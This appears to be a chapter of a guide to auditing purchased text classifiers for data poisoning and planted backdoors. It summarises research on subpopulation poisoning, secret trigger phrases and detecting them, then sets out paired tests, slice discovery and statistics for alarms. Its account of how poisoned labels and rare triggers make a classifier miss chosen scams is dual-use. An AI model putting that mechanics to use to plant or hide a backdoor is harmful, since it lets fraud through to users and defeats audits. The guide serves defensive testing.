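An auditor with limited time wants to know which groups are most at risk. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) studied this in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, using artificial two-dimensional data and census records. They attacked thousands of groups and recorded, for each one, the smallest number of poisoned examples that made a simple linear classifier misclassify half of its members. In one artificial dataset with well-separated labels, this number ranged from about 5% to 36% of the training set's size.

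The best predictor of how easily a group could be poisoned was how much worse a classifier would have to become on the clean data overall to get the group wrong. A group was easy to poison if the classifier could fail on it while still handling everything else well. If the group lay among similar inputs with the same correct label, those inputs counteracted the poisoning. Neither a group's size nor the clean classifier's accuracy on it was a good predictor.

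A buyer can't calculate this without the training data, but the finding suggests looking at messages that differ from the rest in vocabulary or layout, such as automatic delivery notices. This is an extrapolation, since Rose and colleagues tested only linear classifiers and didn't test them on text.

In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) tested text classifiers using online comments with identity annotations from Borkan and colleagues. They reversed the labels of up to two-thirds of the training comments in a chosen group, then trained four small BERT-family models to detect toxic comments. At the highest level of poisoning, target damage was 45% greater in the largest model than in the smallest.

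The size of the model mattered most for medium-sized groups. Poisoning one such group, 314 non-toxic comments that mentioned Buddhists, caused 2 points of damage in the smallest model but 82 in a larger one, which then flagged most of these comments. In the largest groups, the damage was about equal across all four models, and in the smallest groups it averaged only 4 points.

Gupta and colleagues found that poisoning generally did more harm to larger groups. However, they reversed a fixed share of each group's labels, so their attacks on large groups used more poisoned examples. Their results therefore don't show that large groups take fewer examples to poison, and don't necessarily contradict those of Rose and colleagues, who measured how many examples each attack needed. A buyer today still shouldn't assume that a group of a few hundred messages is safe, because modern classifiers are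 often much larger than the models in these experiments.

Subpopulation poisoning also tends to need more examples than a backdoor, because the poisoned labels have to outweigh genuine examples from the same group. A rare trigger doesn't appear in any genuine examples, which may be why a few dozen poisoned examples can create a backdoor even in a large dataset. Rare topics and new kinds of scam are also worth testing early, because the vendor's data may contain few correct examples to outweigh the poisoned ones.

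### Knowing the attacker's objective

In a blog post about their work on *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues claim that defending against a good backdoor is impossible unless the defender knows the attack objective, meaning the behaviour the attacker wants to produce. They call a backdoor good if it preserves the model's abilities and otherwise reasonable behaviour.

Searching for unknown backdoors is difficult for two reasons. First, language models already have many harmless responses that resemble backdoors. For example, the words "Respond Spanish:" make a model answer in Spanish. A search for every such response would produce many false alarms. Second, a good backdoor leaves no trace unless its trigger is present, so a defender who doesn't know what to look for has no way to find it.

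The first reason is much weaker for a classifier than for a chatbot. A two-label classifier can be wrong in only two ways, so in this sense the auditor already knows the possible objectives. The auditor also knows the correct label for many test messages. A death threat is harmful whether or not it mentions a parcel, so the classifier has a fault if the mention makes it label the threat harmless. The fault may not have been planted, since ordinary training also leaves gaps like the one Liu found in PIGuard. Some additions should change the label, however, such as a sentence explaining that the threat is quoted from a novel.

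The second reason is more serious, because knowing that an attacker wants misses does not reveal which messages to test. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* gives a theoretical argument for why this is hard. An attacker who can choose any trigger could take two functions that agree on most inputs and use an input on which they differ as the trigger. A defender given a function and an input would have to decide whether they were the original function and a random input, or the backdoored function and its trigger. In general, the defender could do no better than guess. Correct labels give an auditor an advantage over this defender, but only on the messages the auditor tests.

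Still, "impossible" may be too strong. Some *ToxScreen* models differed from matched clean models by up to 10 points on a standard truthfulness test, even though the test did not contain the trigger. Hughes and colleagues could reply that these were not good backdoors, and a buyer rarely has a matched clean model for comparison.

Other researchers look for traces inside the model. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) exploit the fact that backdoored language models tend to memorise poisoned examples. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a method that identifies part of a trigger from the weights alone, without prior knowledge that a backdoor exists. But the method recovered no triggers from 16 models built to defeat it, so a buyer could not rely on it against a well-prepared attacker.

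An auditor who doesn't know the attacker's objective can work from a list of plausible ones. Each entry should name someone who might gain, the error they would want and the class of inputs it would affect. For example, a delivery fraudster would want the classifier to miss fraudulent messages about parcels. A test for that failure would find it even if the guess about the person was wrong and an employee of the vendor had planted it for some other reason.

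The input class can also be too broad. Suppose the auditor tests harmful messages about online shopping, and the classifier misses every message about parcels, which make up one-tenth of the class. If it misses 5% of the rest, its miss rate on the whole class will be 14.5%, and the auditor can read the missed messages to see what they have in common. If only one message in 100 is about a parcel, the rate will be about 6%, which the auditor could easily attribute to chance. It therefore makes sense to start with broad classes and divide the ones in which a hidden failure would do the most harm.

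### Priorities for the messaging company

The table below ranks the threats to the messaging company on a combined judgement of how much harm each would do, how many people could exploit it and how easily the company could test for it. Each use of a secret phrase could do as much harm as anything else in the table, but this threat ranks low because few people would know the phrase and the company could test only a tiny fraction of possible phrases. A company that expected a single determined attacker should rank it higher.

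| Priority | Possible failure | Harm | Who could exploit it | Ease of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misses on a common subject, such as deliveries | High: fraud reaches many users | Anyone who writes about the subject | Easy: the company can list subjects and use past reports |
| 2 | Misses on a new kind of scam | High: users may not recognise it either | Anyone who runs the scam | Moderate: the company needs recent examples |
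| 3 | Misses in one language, format or style | High: it can affect many kinds of harm | Anyone who can write or translate into it | Easy for languages and formats, harder for styles |
| 4 | False alarms on a brand, group or subject | Medium: harmless messages disappear | A competitor, or someone hostile to the group | Easy: the company can list names and has many harmless messages |
| 5 | False alarms on many ordinary messages | Medium: the company may raise the threshold | Anyone who wants a weaker filter | Easy: the overall false alarm rate rises |
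| 6 | Misses on messages with one trigger word | High, but only when someone uses the word | The attacker and anyone who learns the word | Moderate: the company can try a large vocabulary |
| 7 | Misses on messages with a secret phrase | High, but only when someone uses the phrase | The attacker and anyone who learns the phrase | Hard: there are too many possible phrases |
| 8 | Errors in a cluster with no obvious name | Low to medium: the attacker may struggle to write messages that fit | An attacker with similar data | Hard: the company's clusters may not match the attacker's |

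## Building tests for one input class at a time

To test for a threat such as missed delivery scams, an auditor needs delivery messages with known correct labels and something to compare the classifier's errors with. The work usually goes in this order:

1. List the input classes to test, starting from the company's content policy and its ranked threats.
2. Collect or write texts for each class.
3. Have people independent of the vendor decide the correct label of each text.
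4. Add control classes, which resemble the class under test but differ from it in one respect.
5. Run the classifier on all the texts, along with a reference model, meaning a classifier for the same task that someone else trained independently.
6. Run paired tests on the classes that look weak or matter most.

### Choosing the classes

The content policy sets out what the classifier should catch, so each ban in it, such as those on threats, fraud and impersonation, gives one broad class of harmful messages to start from. Skipping a ban because it looks minor is risky. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guardrail models, which are classifiers that screen the text going into and out of chatbots, on examples built from written safety policies. On the Instagram examples, the models' average F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that falls with misses and false alarms) was 0.715 for hate speech but only 0.273 for identity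 misrepresentation. Delivery fraudsters often pose as couriers, so the messaging company would want to know if its classifier had a similar weakness.

People who deal with harmful messages every day know of failures that no policy mentions. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a set of tests for hate-speech classifiers, after interviewing 21 employees of 16 organisations, most of which monitor and report online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems flag people who quote abuse in order to condemn it, so the researchers added a test for this. Perspective, the comment-rating service, labelled only 15.6% of those texts correctly. The messaging company could also interview its fraud team and the staff who handle complaints.

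The researchers drew 59 candidate tests from the interviews and earlier research, and kept 29. They dropped the test for hateful humour, among others, because people disagree about whether a joke is hateful. An auditor will also have to drop unclear cases, so the tests will miss any failure that affects only those cases.

### Natural and machine-written texts

Messages reported by users are the best source of realistic wording, but they include only what somebody noticed, and there may be very few of them for a new scam. Public test sets are larger, though the vendor may have trained on them, as happened with PIGuard.

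A language model can write hundreds of examples in minutes, but they may be too easy. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems that screen text for chatbots. For most kinds of harm, it used 30 texts written by the researchers, 40 from existing collections and 30 from a language model. In the first run, a small Mistral model detected about 97% of the harmful texts and ranked first by a wide margin. A modified Mistral model had written the machine-generated texts, and the researchers suspected that the small model was recognizing a related model's style. After another model reworded those texts, the small model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed materially. Only about a third of the harmful texts were machine-written, so its score on those texts alone fell by roughly nine points.

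Even after the rewording, the machine-written texts were slightly easier than the rest for 20 of 24 systems, by a median of 2.8 points. One possible reason is that a language model shortlisted the candidates before people made the final selection, and it may have favoured obviously harmful ones. If the company tests machine-written delivery scams against natural scams of other kinds, this difference could hide a real weakness. Every class in a comparison should therefore have the same mix of natural and machine-written texts.

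Machine-written texts also need checking for unnatural wording and wrong labels. When Waibl and colleagues reworded a set of chatbot answers, the rewording sometimes changed the meaning and often dropped words that had softened the original. People should judge the final version of a text, since the last edit may have made its label wrong.

### Checking the labels

The vendor's labels can't be trusted here, because whoever altered the training data may have altered the test data too. Röttger and colleagues had five trained annotators label each of their 3,901 texts. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label on all but 22 texts. The researchers removed those 22 and every other text made from the same templates, 173 in total. Their texts were short sentences written to be unambiguous, so a company that uses real messages should expect more disagreement.

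Wrong labels in the test set look like misses by the classifier. If five of 100 supposedly harmful messages are in fact harmless, a perfect classifier will appear to have a miss rate of 5%. The annotators should follow the company's policy and should not see the classifier's output, which might sway them. They may find that the vendor defines harm more narrowly than the company does, which is a good reason to buy a different product but isn't evidence of poisoning.

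### Control classes and reference models

If the classifier misses 30% of harmful messages about deliveries, it might miss 30% of all harmful messages, or these messages might be difficult for any classifier. A control class of harmful messages about other subjects tests the first explanation, and a reference model tests the second.

The auditor also needs harmless controls. Röttger and colleagues wrote theirs by making minimal changes to hateful texts, such as turning "I hate immigrants" into "I love immigrants". Perspective caught every direct threat against a group in their tests, but it also flagged 96% of harmless sentences such as "No Muslim deserves to die", so it probably caught some of the threats by reacting to a group's name next to a violent word. A second commercial product, SiftNinja, labelled 86.6% of the harmless texts correctly but only 9.0% of the hateful ones. These results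 date from 2020 and 2021, but a test with only one kind of text would be just as misleading today.

No single miss rate is normal for a text classifier. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that the guardrail model Llama Guard 3 missed 2.1% of the harmful prompts in one public test set and 50.0% in another, while ShieldGemma missed 56.9% and 42.5% on the same two sets. Neither set was harder for both models. An auditor should therefore measure the gap between a classifier's miss rates on two input classes and compare it with the same gap for a reference model, rather than compare miss rates on one class.

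The hate-speech tests include a good example. The researchers fine-tuned the same language model, BERT, on two different public datasets, and tested both versions on sentences that differed only in the group they mentioned:

| Group mentioned | BERT, first dataset | BERT, second dataset | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.9% correct | 52.3% correct | 80.5% correct |
| Disabled people | 71.0% correct | 37.1% correct | 79.8% correct |
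| Muslims | 72.2% correct | 73.6% correct | 79.6% correct |

Perspective's results rule out the explanation that sentences about women are hard to classify, which an auditor might infer from the first column alone. The second column shows that different training data can move the weakness to another group. Nobody is known to have poisoned either dataset, so such a gap, like PIGuard's, does not prove poisoning, even when the reference model doesn't share it.

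Two reference models, preferably from different developers, are better than one. Classifiers trained on the same public dataset could have learned the same poisoned examples, in which case comparing them would show nothing unusual. A buyer who cannot get a second classifier can ask a general language model whether each text is harmful. In Waibl and colleagues' comparison, the best specialised classifier detected 94.9% of harmful requests, and gpt-oss-120b, a general model with public weights, detected 93.5% with a false alarm rate of 0.3%. The difference in detection was not statistically significant, and the general model cost about six cents per thousand texts.

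### Paired tests

Two sets of real messages always differ in more than one way. Delivery scams, for example, may be shorter than other scams or contain more links. A paired test avoids this problem by using each text twice, with and without one added feature. The auditor takes texts that the classifier labels correctly, adds the feature, has someone confirm that the correct label hasn't changed, and counts how many of the classifier's labels change.

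Some labels will change whatever the auditor adds. If a harmful message scores 0.52 and the threshold is 0.50, almost any extra sentence could push it below. The selection of texts makes this look worse, because a classifier that starts with every label right can only lose. So each text also needs a neutral version, with an addition of about the same length in the same position:

| Feature under test | Altered version | Neutral version |
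|---|---|---|
| Name | Mentions a real courier firm | Mentions an invented firm |
| Citation | Ends by citing a news article | Ends with an equally long sentence that cites nothing |
| Language | Translated into Portuguese | Translated into another language the classifier supports |
| Format | Laid out as an automatic notice | Laid out as a list |

If *n* texts go through the test, *b* of them change label only with the feature and *c* only with the neutral addition, the feature's effect is

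(*b* − *c*)/*n*.

Texts that change with both additions or with neither cancel out. A buyer who receives scores should also record how much each score changed.

Checking the correct label takes the most work, and translation makes it harder. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) adapted the hate-speech tests to ten languages but left out slurs that a group has reclaimed, because most of the languages had no direct equivalent. If a threat sounds like a joke once translated, the classifier may be correct to label it differently.

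### The three tests of CheckList

A paired test is one of several kinds of behavioural test, which judge software by its output alone. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought this approach from software engineering to language models with a method and toolkit called CheckList. It has three types of test, which the messaging company could use like this:

| Type | What the auditor expects | Example |
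|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | The right label on simple texts | The classifier flags "I will burn your house down" |
| Invariance | The same label after an irrelevant change | It still flags a threat when the courier's name changes |
| Directional expectation | A change in a known direction, or at least none in the opposite one | The score of a delivery notice does not fall when someone adds "Reply with your bank password" |

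Invariance and directional tests work on unlabelled messages because they compare the classifier's output before and after a change to the message. A company with millions of unlabelled messages and few annotators can therefore run these tests widely and have the annotators check only the messages with unexpected results.

In late 2019, the researchers tested three commercial products that judged whether a text was positive or negative. The table gives the share of cases in which each product failed:

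| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one place name with another | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Add a random web address or user name | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% |
| Add a negative phrase (the score should not rise) | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |
| Recognise a late negation ("I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't") | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% |

In the first two rows, the researchers counted a failure only if the label changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1, so they ignored texts that barely crossed a threshold. These products are long out of date, but the figures show how unstable an ordinary classifier can be. An auditor who saw one product's output change in a fifth of cases when the city changed might have suspected a trigger.

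Simple sentences written for testing revealed faults that did not show up on real texts. A BERT classifier misclassified 8.5% of real film reviews that contained a negation, but 74.0% of sentences like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great". Real reviews usually contain other clues to the writer's opinion, so a classifier can often label them correctly even if it mishandles the negation.

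The team behind Microsoft's product had already tested it extensively, but found many previously unknown faults in about five hours with the method. In a separate study, 18 people with experience of language software had two hours to test another model. On average, those without help found 2.2 serious faults, those with a list of abilities to test found 5.5, and those who also had tools for generating examples found 6.2. Most of the gain came from the list, which suggests that choosing the classes is a good use of an auditor's time.

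Ribeiro and colleagues note that the method isn't directly suited to worst-case security problems, which would include a backdoor with a secret phrase.

### When a single word changes the label

*Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) measured how often changing one word can flip the label an unpoisoned classifier gives a text. The researchers took a BERT classifier for news topics and another for film reviews, and tried every word in a vocabulary of about 30,000 as a replacement at every position in each text. For 95% of the words, substitution at some position changed the label of at least 6.5% of the news articles and 12.4% of the reviews. The most powerful 0.1%, about 30 words, could change up to 38.7% of the articles and 49.4% of the reviews. In related tests, the word "online" repeatedly caused business news to be classified as technology news.

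The researchers call the share of texts that a word *w* can flip κ(*w*). A classifier's robustness, ρ, is the share of all text-and-word pairs in which the word cannot flip the text at any position. The two are related by

ρ = 1 − (average of κ over all words).

A hate-speech classifier had an accuracy of 94.5% but an estimated ρ of 72.6%. The average word could therefore flip the classifier's label on at least 27% of the texts, a weakness that accuracy does not measure. The true share may be higher because the estimation method can miss some flips.

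A paired test should change the classifier's label far less often than these figures suggest, because the auditor adds the feature at one chosen position and doesn't search for the worst one. Many of the replacements also produced nonsense. When the researchers showed people only fluent replacements, people judged the original label still correct for 87% of the news articles and 93% of the reviews. In the remaining cases, the meaning had arguably changed, and the classifier may have been right. *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (Chandler, 2025) describes a cheaper check in which a large language model compares the two versions. In an audit, a model could check the texts first, and people could then read every text on which the result depends.

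A single neutral addition is therefore a weak control. A better control is to add a few dozen neutral words or sentences separately to the same texts and record the range of label changes they cause. If the word "parcel" changes 30% of the labels, it stands out when the neutral additions each change between 2% and 8%, but not when some of them also change 30%. A probe battery extends the comparison to a fixed set of candidate phrases.

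Reference models also help distinguish an ordinary mistake from a planted trigger. "Online" probably appears more often in technology news than in business news, so other news classifiers may well make the same mistake. A planted trigger should affect only classifiers trained on the poisoned data. The comparison is not conclusive, because two sound classifiers can also have different weaknesses, as the two versions of BERT did.

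### Searching for weak groups automatically

All the tests so far require the auditor to name a class. A classifier may also fail on a group that nobody has thought to name, a problem known in medicine as hidden stratification. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that detected collapsed lungs on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.87. A radiologist reading its errors noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube that doctors use to treat the condition. The AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The untreated patients most needed a diagnosis, but 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had already been treated.

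Reading the errors is the simplest way to find such a group, and an auditor should always do it. But the auditor has to spot a pattern, and a rare group may contribute only two or three errors. The company's existing categories may not help either. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that serious failures in medical imaging do not always correspond to the information developers have recorded about each case.

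Slice discovery automates the search. A slice is a group of inputs with something in common, and the aim is to find a group *S* for which

error rate in *S* > overall error rate + ε,

where ε is the smallest difference worth investigating. Any collection of misclassified texts satisfies this, so the group must also make sense to a person.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known method for finding groups of inputs on which a model performs poorly, developed for images and medical signals. First, a neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, so that similar inputs have similar lists. An algorithm then groups inputs that are similar both in content and in how the model handled them. Finally, the method generates a short description of each group. It needs only the inputs, their correct labels and the audited model's predictions, so a buyer could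 use it without access to the weights. In 1,235 trials with known weak groups, it found 36% of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It missed the rest even though the data contained examples of every group.

*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) later adapted the idea to text and added a person who confirms whether a suggested comment belongs to the group. On a collection of toxic and harmless comments, the method learned to recognise comments about women or Christians from a few hundred answers. It did worse on groups defined by readers' reactions, such as comments that people disagreed with. Delivery messages should be among the easier groups to recover because they share obvious vocabulary, and styles should be among the harder ones. But the experiment used groups that people had already defined, so it doesn't show how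 well the method would find an unknown one.

*ProbeLLM* (2026) applies a similar method to the mistakes of large language models. It groups the mistakes, then has another language model compare them with similar cases that the audited model handled correctly and describe what went wrong. *BehaviorBox* (2025) looks for kinds of text on which two language models perform differently. Without needing correct labels, an auditor could similarly group the messages on which the audited classifier and a reference model disagree.

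Any group found this way still needs a fresh test. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that an algorithm may return only the part of a group on which the model fails, while the model does well on the group as a whole. If the algorithm returns 40 missed messages about deliveries, the auditor should define "delivery message" in words, collect new examples and test the model on them.

Slice discovery can only find groups in the data it is given. If no test message contains the trigger, there are no triggered errors to group. The company can improve its chances by including recent fraud reports, customer complaints and messages from new markets, but a secret phrase probably won't appear in any of them.

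### A worked example: delivery messages

The messaging company starts with the threat at the top of its list. It defines a delivery message as an English message of up to 100 words that refers to sending, transporting or collecting a parcel. Takeaway food doesn't count. The auditor assembles 200 harmful delivery messages, 140 of them from user reports and 60 machine-written, and three control sets with the same mix. Two employees label every message without seeing the classifier's output, and the auditor replaces any message on which they disagree. The reference model's threshold gives it about the same false alarm rate as the audited classifier on ordinary messages. The (invented) results are:

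| Messages | Number | Errors by audited classifier | Errors by reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, about a delivery | 200 | 62 (31%) | 18 (9%) |
| Harmful, about something else | 200 | 10 (5%) | 14 (7%) |
| Harmless, about a delivery | 200 | 0 (0%) | 3 (1.5%) |
| Harmless, about something else | 200 | 2 (1%) | 2 (1%) |

The audited classifier's miss rate is 26 percentage points higher for messages about deliveries than for messages about other subjects. The reference model's is 2 points higher, so the delivery messages are not especially hard to classify. Something other than the subject, such as the number of links, could still explain the audited classifier's larger gap.

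For the paired test, the auditor takes the 180 harmful messages about other subjects that both classifiers flagged. One version of each ends with "The parcel is at the depot" and the other with "The library is on the corner". The two employees read all the new versions and reject six messages. One of these was the threat "I'll be at your door at six", which with a parcel added could have come from a courier. That leaves 174:

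| Result | Audited classifier | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Label changed with neither sentence | 121 | 166 |
| Changed only with the parcel sentence | 45 | 3 |
| Changed only with the library sentence | 2 | 2 |
| Changed with both | 6 | 3 |
| **Total** | **174** | **174** |

The parcel sentence changed 51 of the audited classifier's labels (29%) and the library sentence changed 8 (5%). The effect of the parcel sentence is (45 − 2)/174, or about 25 percentage points. For the reference model it is (3 − 2)/174, or less than one point. Before relying on the difference, the auditor would check that it is too large to be due to chance.

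The test has used only one sentence about parcels, and its effect might come from the word "depot". So the auditor repeats the test with ten other delivery sentences, some of them at the start of the message, and 30 more neutral ones. If all the delivery sentences change between 20% and 35% of the labels and no neutral sentence changes more than 8%, the classifier mishandles the subject of deliveries in general. If only the sentences with "depot" have an effect, the auditor should test that word as a possible trigger and look for another reason why the classifier missed delivery messages that don't contain it.

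## Setting sample sizes and alarm levels

The classifier in the worked example missed so many delivery scams that chance was an unlikely explanation. Smaller failures are harder to distinguish from chance, so before running a test, the auditor should work out how many texts each input class needs and how many misses will trigger an alarm.

### How many texts it takes to see one miss

The simplest case is a class in which the classifier should never fail, such as plainly worded death threats. A single miss is then worth investigating, and the auditor only needs enough texts to have a good chance of seeing one. If the classifier misses a share *p* of such texts, it will catch all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, provided the texts are independent. For a 95% chance of at least one miss, this probability must be no more than 0.05:

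(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

| True miss rate | Texts needed | 3/*p* |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 15 |
| 5% | 59 | 60 |
| 1% | 299 | 300 |

The last column uses a shortcut called the rule of three, which says that *n* is about 3/*p*. It works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Conversely, if the classifier misses none of *n* texts, the auditor can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 3% for 100 texts. Drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that did not occur in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups of patients.

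A clean result sets an upper limit on the miss rate, and that limit falls slowly as the sample grows. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that lowering it to 0.1% would take 2,995 texts with no misses, and recommends that evaluators publish the limit instead of writing that they observed no failures. The limit applies only to texts like the ones tested, so a thousand clean results on English threats put no limit on the miss rate for Portuguese threats.

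Texts made from the same template are not independent, because a classifier that misses one will probably miss others. A standard correction divides the number of texts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of texts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten texts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 100 texts carry about as much information as 53 independent ones. The correction can be much larger. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. The easiest solution is to use each template only once.

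### Allowing for normal misses

In most classes, even a sound classifier misses something. Suppose its normal miss rate is 5%. It would miss five of 100 texts on average, but the number would vary from one set of texts to the next. The probability of exactly *k* misses is given by the binomial formula:

P(*k* misses) = [*n*! / (*k*!(*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Adding up the terms gives a 6.3% chance of nine or more misses and a 2.8% chance of ten or more. An auditor who tests one class and accepts up to a 5% risk of flagging a sound classifier should therefore set the alarm at ten misses.

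The same sums give an exact 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate, called the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its lower end is the miss rate at which there is a 2.5% chance of seeing at least the observed number of misses, and its upper end is the rate at which there is a 2.5% chance of seeing at most that number. Five misses in 100 give an interval of 1.6% to 11.3%, so a class with an ordinary result could still have twice the normal miss rate. Fourteen misses in 100 give an interval of 7.9% to 22.4%.

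Many people instead use the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which works poorly in small tests. After zero misses, for example, the interval has zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 100 questions and found that these 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals over exact ones, which tend to be wider than necessary. For an alarm that may lead to a dispute with a vendor, the exact method's guarantee seems worth the extra width.

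### Testing 40 classes at once

Suppose the messaging company tests 40 input classes with 100 harmful texts each, and raises an alarm for any class with ten or more misses. If the classifier is sound and misses 5% of every class, each class has a 2.8% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one false alarm across the 40 classes is 68%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. This works because the probability of at least one of several events never exceeds the sum of their probabilities, even if the events are related. For an overall risk of 5%, each of the 40 classes is allowed a risk of 0.05/40, or 0.125%. A sound classifier has a 0.146% chance of 13 or more misses, which is slightly too high, and a 0.046% chance of 14 or more. The alarm level is therefore 14 misses, and the overall risk of a mistaken alarm is just under 2%.

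At this level, the audit would almost certainly detect a class with a true miss rate of 25%, but would overlook one with a rate of 15% about a third of the time. Other sample sizes give these results:

| Texts per class | Alarm at | Detection if true miss rate is 10% | If 15% | If 25% | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 misses | 6% | 33% | 91% | 2,000 |
| 100 | 14 misses | 12% | 65% | 99.8% | 4,000 |
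| 200 | 21 misses | 44% | 97% | over 99.9% | 8,000 |

A reference model would need the same number of queries again. Testing for false alarms as well, with 100 harmless texts per class, would double the number of tests to 80 and halve the risk allowed for each. The alarm level for misses would stay at 14, and the level for false alarms would be six if their normal rate is 1%.

These calculations depend heavily on the normal miss rate. If a sound classifier misses 8% of each class rather than 5%, its chance of reaching 14 misses in a class rises from 0.05% to 2.8%, and an audit of 40 classes would raise at least one false alarm about two times in three. The auditor should therefore check the rate against the control classes and the reference model.

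The correction also matters when the company wants to declare classes safe. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) points out, for software that reads financial documents, that separate 95% limits do not give 95% confidence in all of them together. If the classifier missed nothing in any of the 40 classes, the limit for one class alone would be 3.0%, but each limit would have to be 6.5% for 95% confidence in all 40 at once.

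Bonferroni is strict, and some auditors may prefer to limit the expected share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies to groups of people, does this by ranking the classes from most to least surprising result. The limit is 0.125% for the first class, as in Bonferroni, 0.25% for the second, 0.375% for the third and so on, and the method flags every class down to the last one that meets its limit. If one class had 20 misses and another had 13, it would flag both, whereas Bonferroni would flag only the first. Bonferroni can also be stricter than necessary when classes overlap, as Portuguese messages and delivery messages do. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) offers a method that resamples the test data and covers any number of overlapping groups.

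### McNemar's test for paired texts

A paired test needs a different calculation. A borderline text may change label with either addition, so the two sets of results are not independent. McNemar's test accounts for this by using only the discordant pairs, which are the *b* texts that change label only with the feature and the *c* texts that change label only with the neutral addition.

If the feature has no special effect, each discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact test calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. With many discordant pairs, the auditor can instead compare

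*z* = (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*)

with the normal distribution, where a value beyond 1.96 in either direction has a 5% chance.

In the worked example, 45 texts changed only with the parcel sentence and two only with the library sentence. That gives a *z* of 6.3, and the exact probability of a split this uneven is about one in 60 billion. The reference model's split was three to two, as even as five pairs can be.

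The choice of method matters more when the numbers are small. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give the example of 21 children, two of whom had over-reactive airways before a stem cell transplant and eight afterwards. The discordant pairs split seven to one. The normal approximation gives a p-value of 3.4% and the exact test gives 7.0%, on opposite sides of the usual 5% limit. The mid-*p* test, a compromise that counts only half the probability of the observed split, gives 3.9%.

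Fagerland and colleagues compared the tests in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. With a permitted error rate of 5%, the exact test's error rate never exceeded 3.7%, which made the test less able to detect real effects. The mid-*p* test's error rate came closer to 5% without exceeding it, and they recommend it over the exact test. However, *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, uses the exact test when there are fewer than 25 discordant pairs.

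For a single paired test, mid-*p* is a sensible choice. But the comparison covered only the 5% level, and an auditor who runs 40 paired tests needs a level of 0.125% for each. The exact test is safer there, since its guarantee holds at any level. It needs at least 11 discordant pairs to raise an alarm, and if there are only 11, all must be in the same direction.

### Scores and the reference model

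A label records only which side of the threshold a text is on. In an example of Miller's, a model's probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and rounding them to yes or no triples the variance. An auditor would then need three times as many texts for the same precision. The loss varies. *Checking assumptions*, an article on health research, describes a case where splitting a measurement at its median loses as much statistical power as discarding 36% of the data. The loss grows as the split moves away from the median, as it does with a threshold that only 5% of harmful texts fall below.

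Suppose a paired test of 50 texts changes three labels, all in the suspected direction. By the exact test, a split at least that uneven has a 25% chance of occurring if the feature has no effect. Suppose also that the feature lowers the score by an average of 0.06 more than the neutral addition does, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in these differences. The standard error is 0.15/√50, or 0.021, so the average is 2.8 standard errors from zero, which has less than a 1% chance of occurring if there is no effect. Comparing scores can therefore detect an effect that comparing labels misses. The effect may not matter to users, though, because most of the texts were still flagged.

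If the score differences are very uneven, the auditor can use a sign-flip test. The test randomly reverses the sign of each text's difference, repeats this thousands of times, and counts how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the observed average.

Even a clear effect may be one that any classifier would show, so the auditor should subtract the reference model's effect on the same texts. If *b*′ and *c*′ are the reference model's counts, the extra effect in the audited classifier is

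[(*b* − *c*) − (*b*′ − *c*′)]/*n*.

For the parcel sentence, this is (43 − 1)/174, or 24 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 17 to 31 if the two models' changes are unrelated. When each model is tested separately, a significant result for only one does not show that the models differ, because two similar effects can fall on opposite sides of the significance limit.

Scores from two models are harder to compare because one model may score nearly everything close to 0 or 1 while the other uses the whole range. To adjust for this, the auditor can divide each model's average change by the typical change that neutral sentences cause in that model. When comparing labels, the auditor should fix both thresholds before seeing the results. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* warns medical researchers about cut-offs chosen after repeated analyses of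 the same data. An auditor who tries thresholds until one produces an alarm makes the same mistake.

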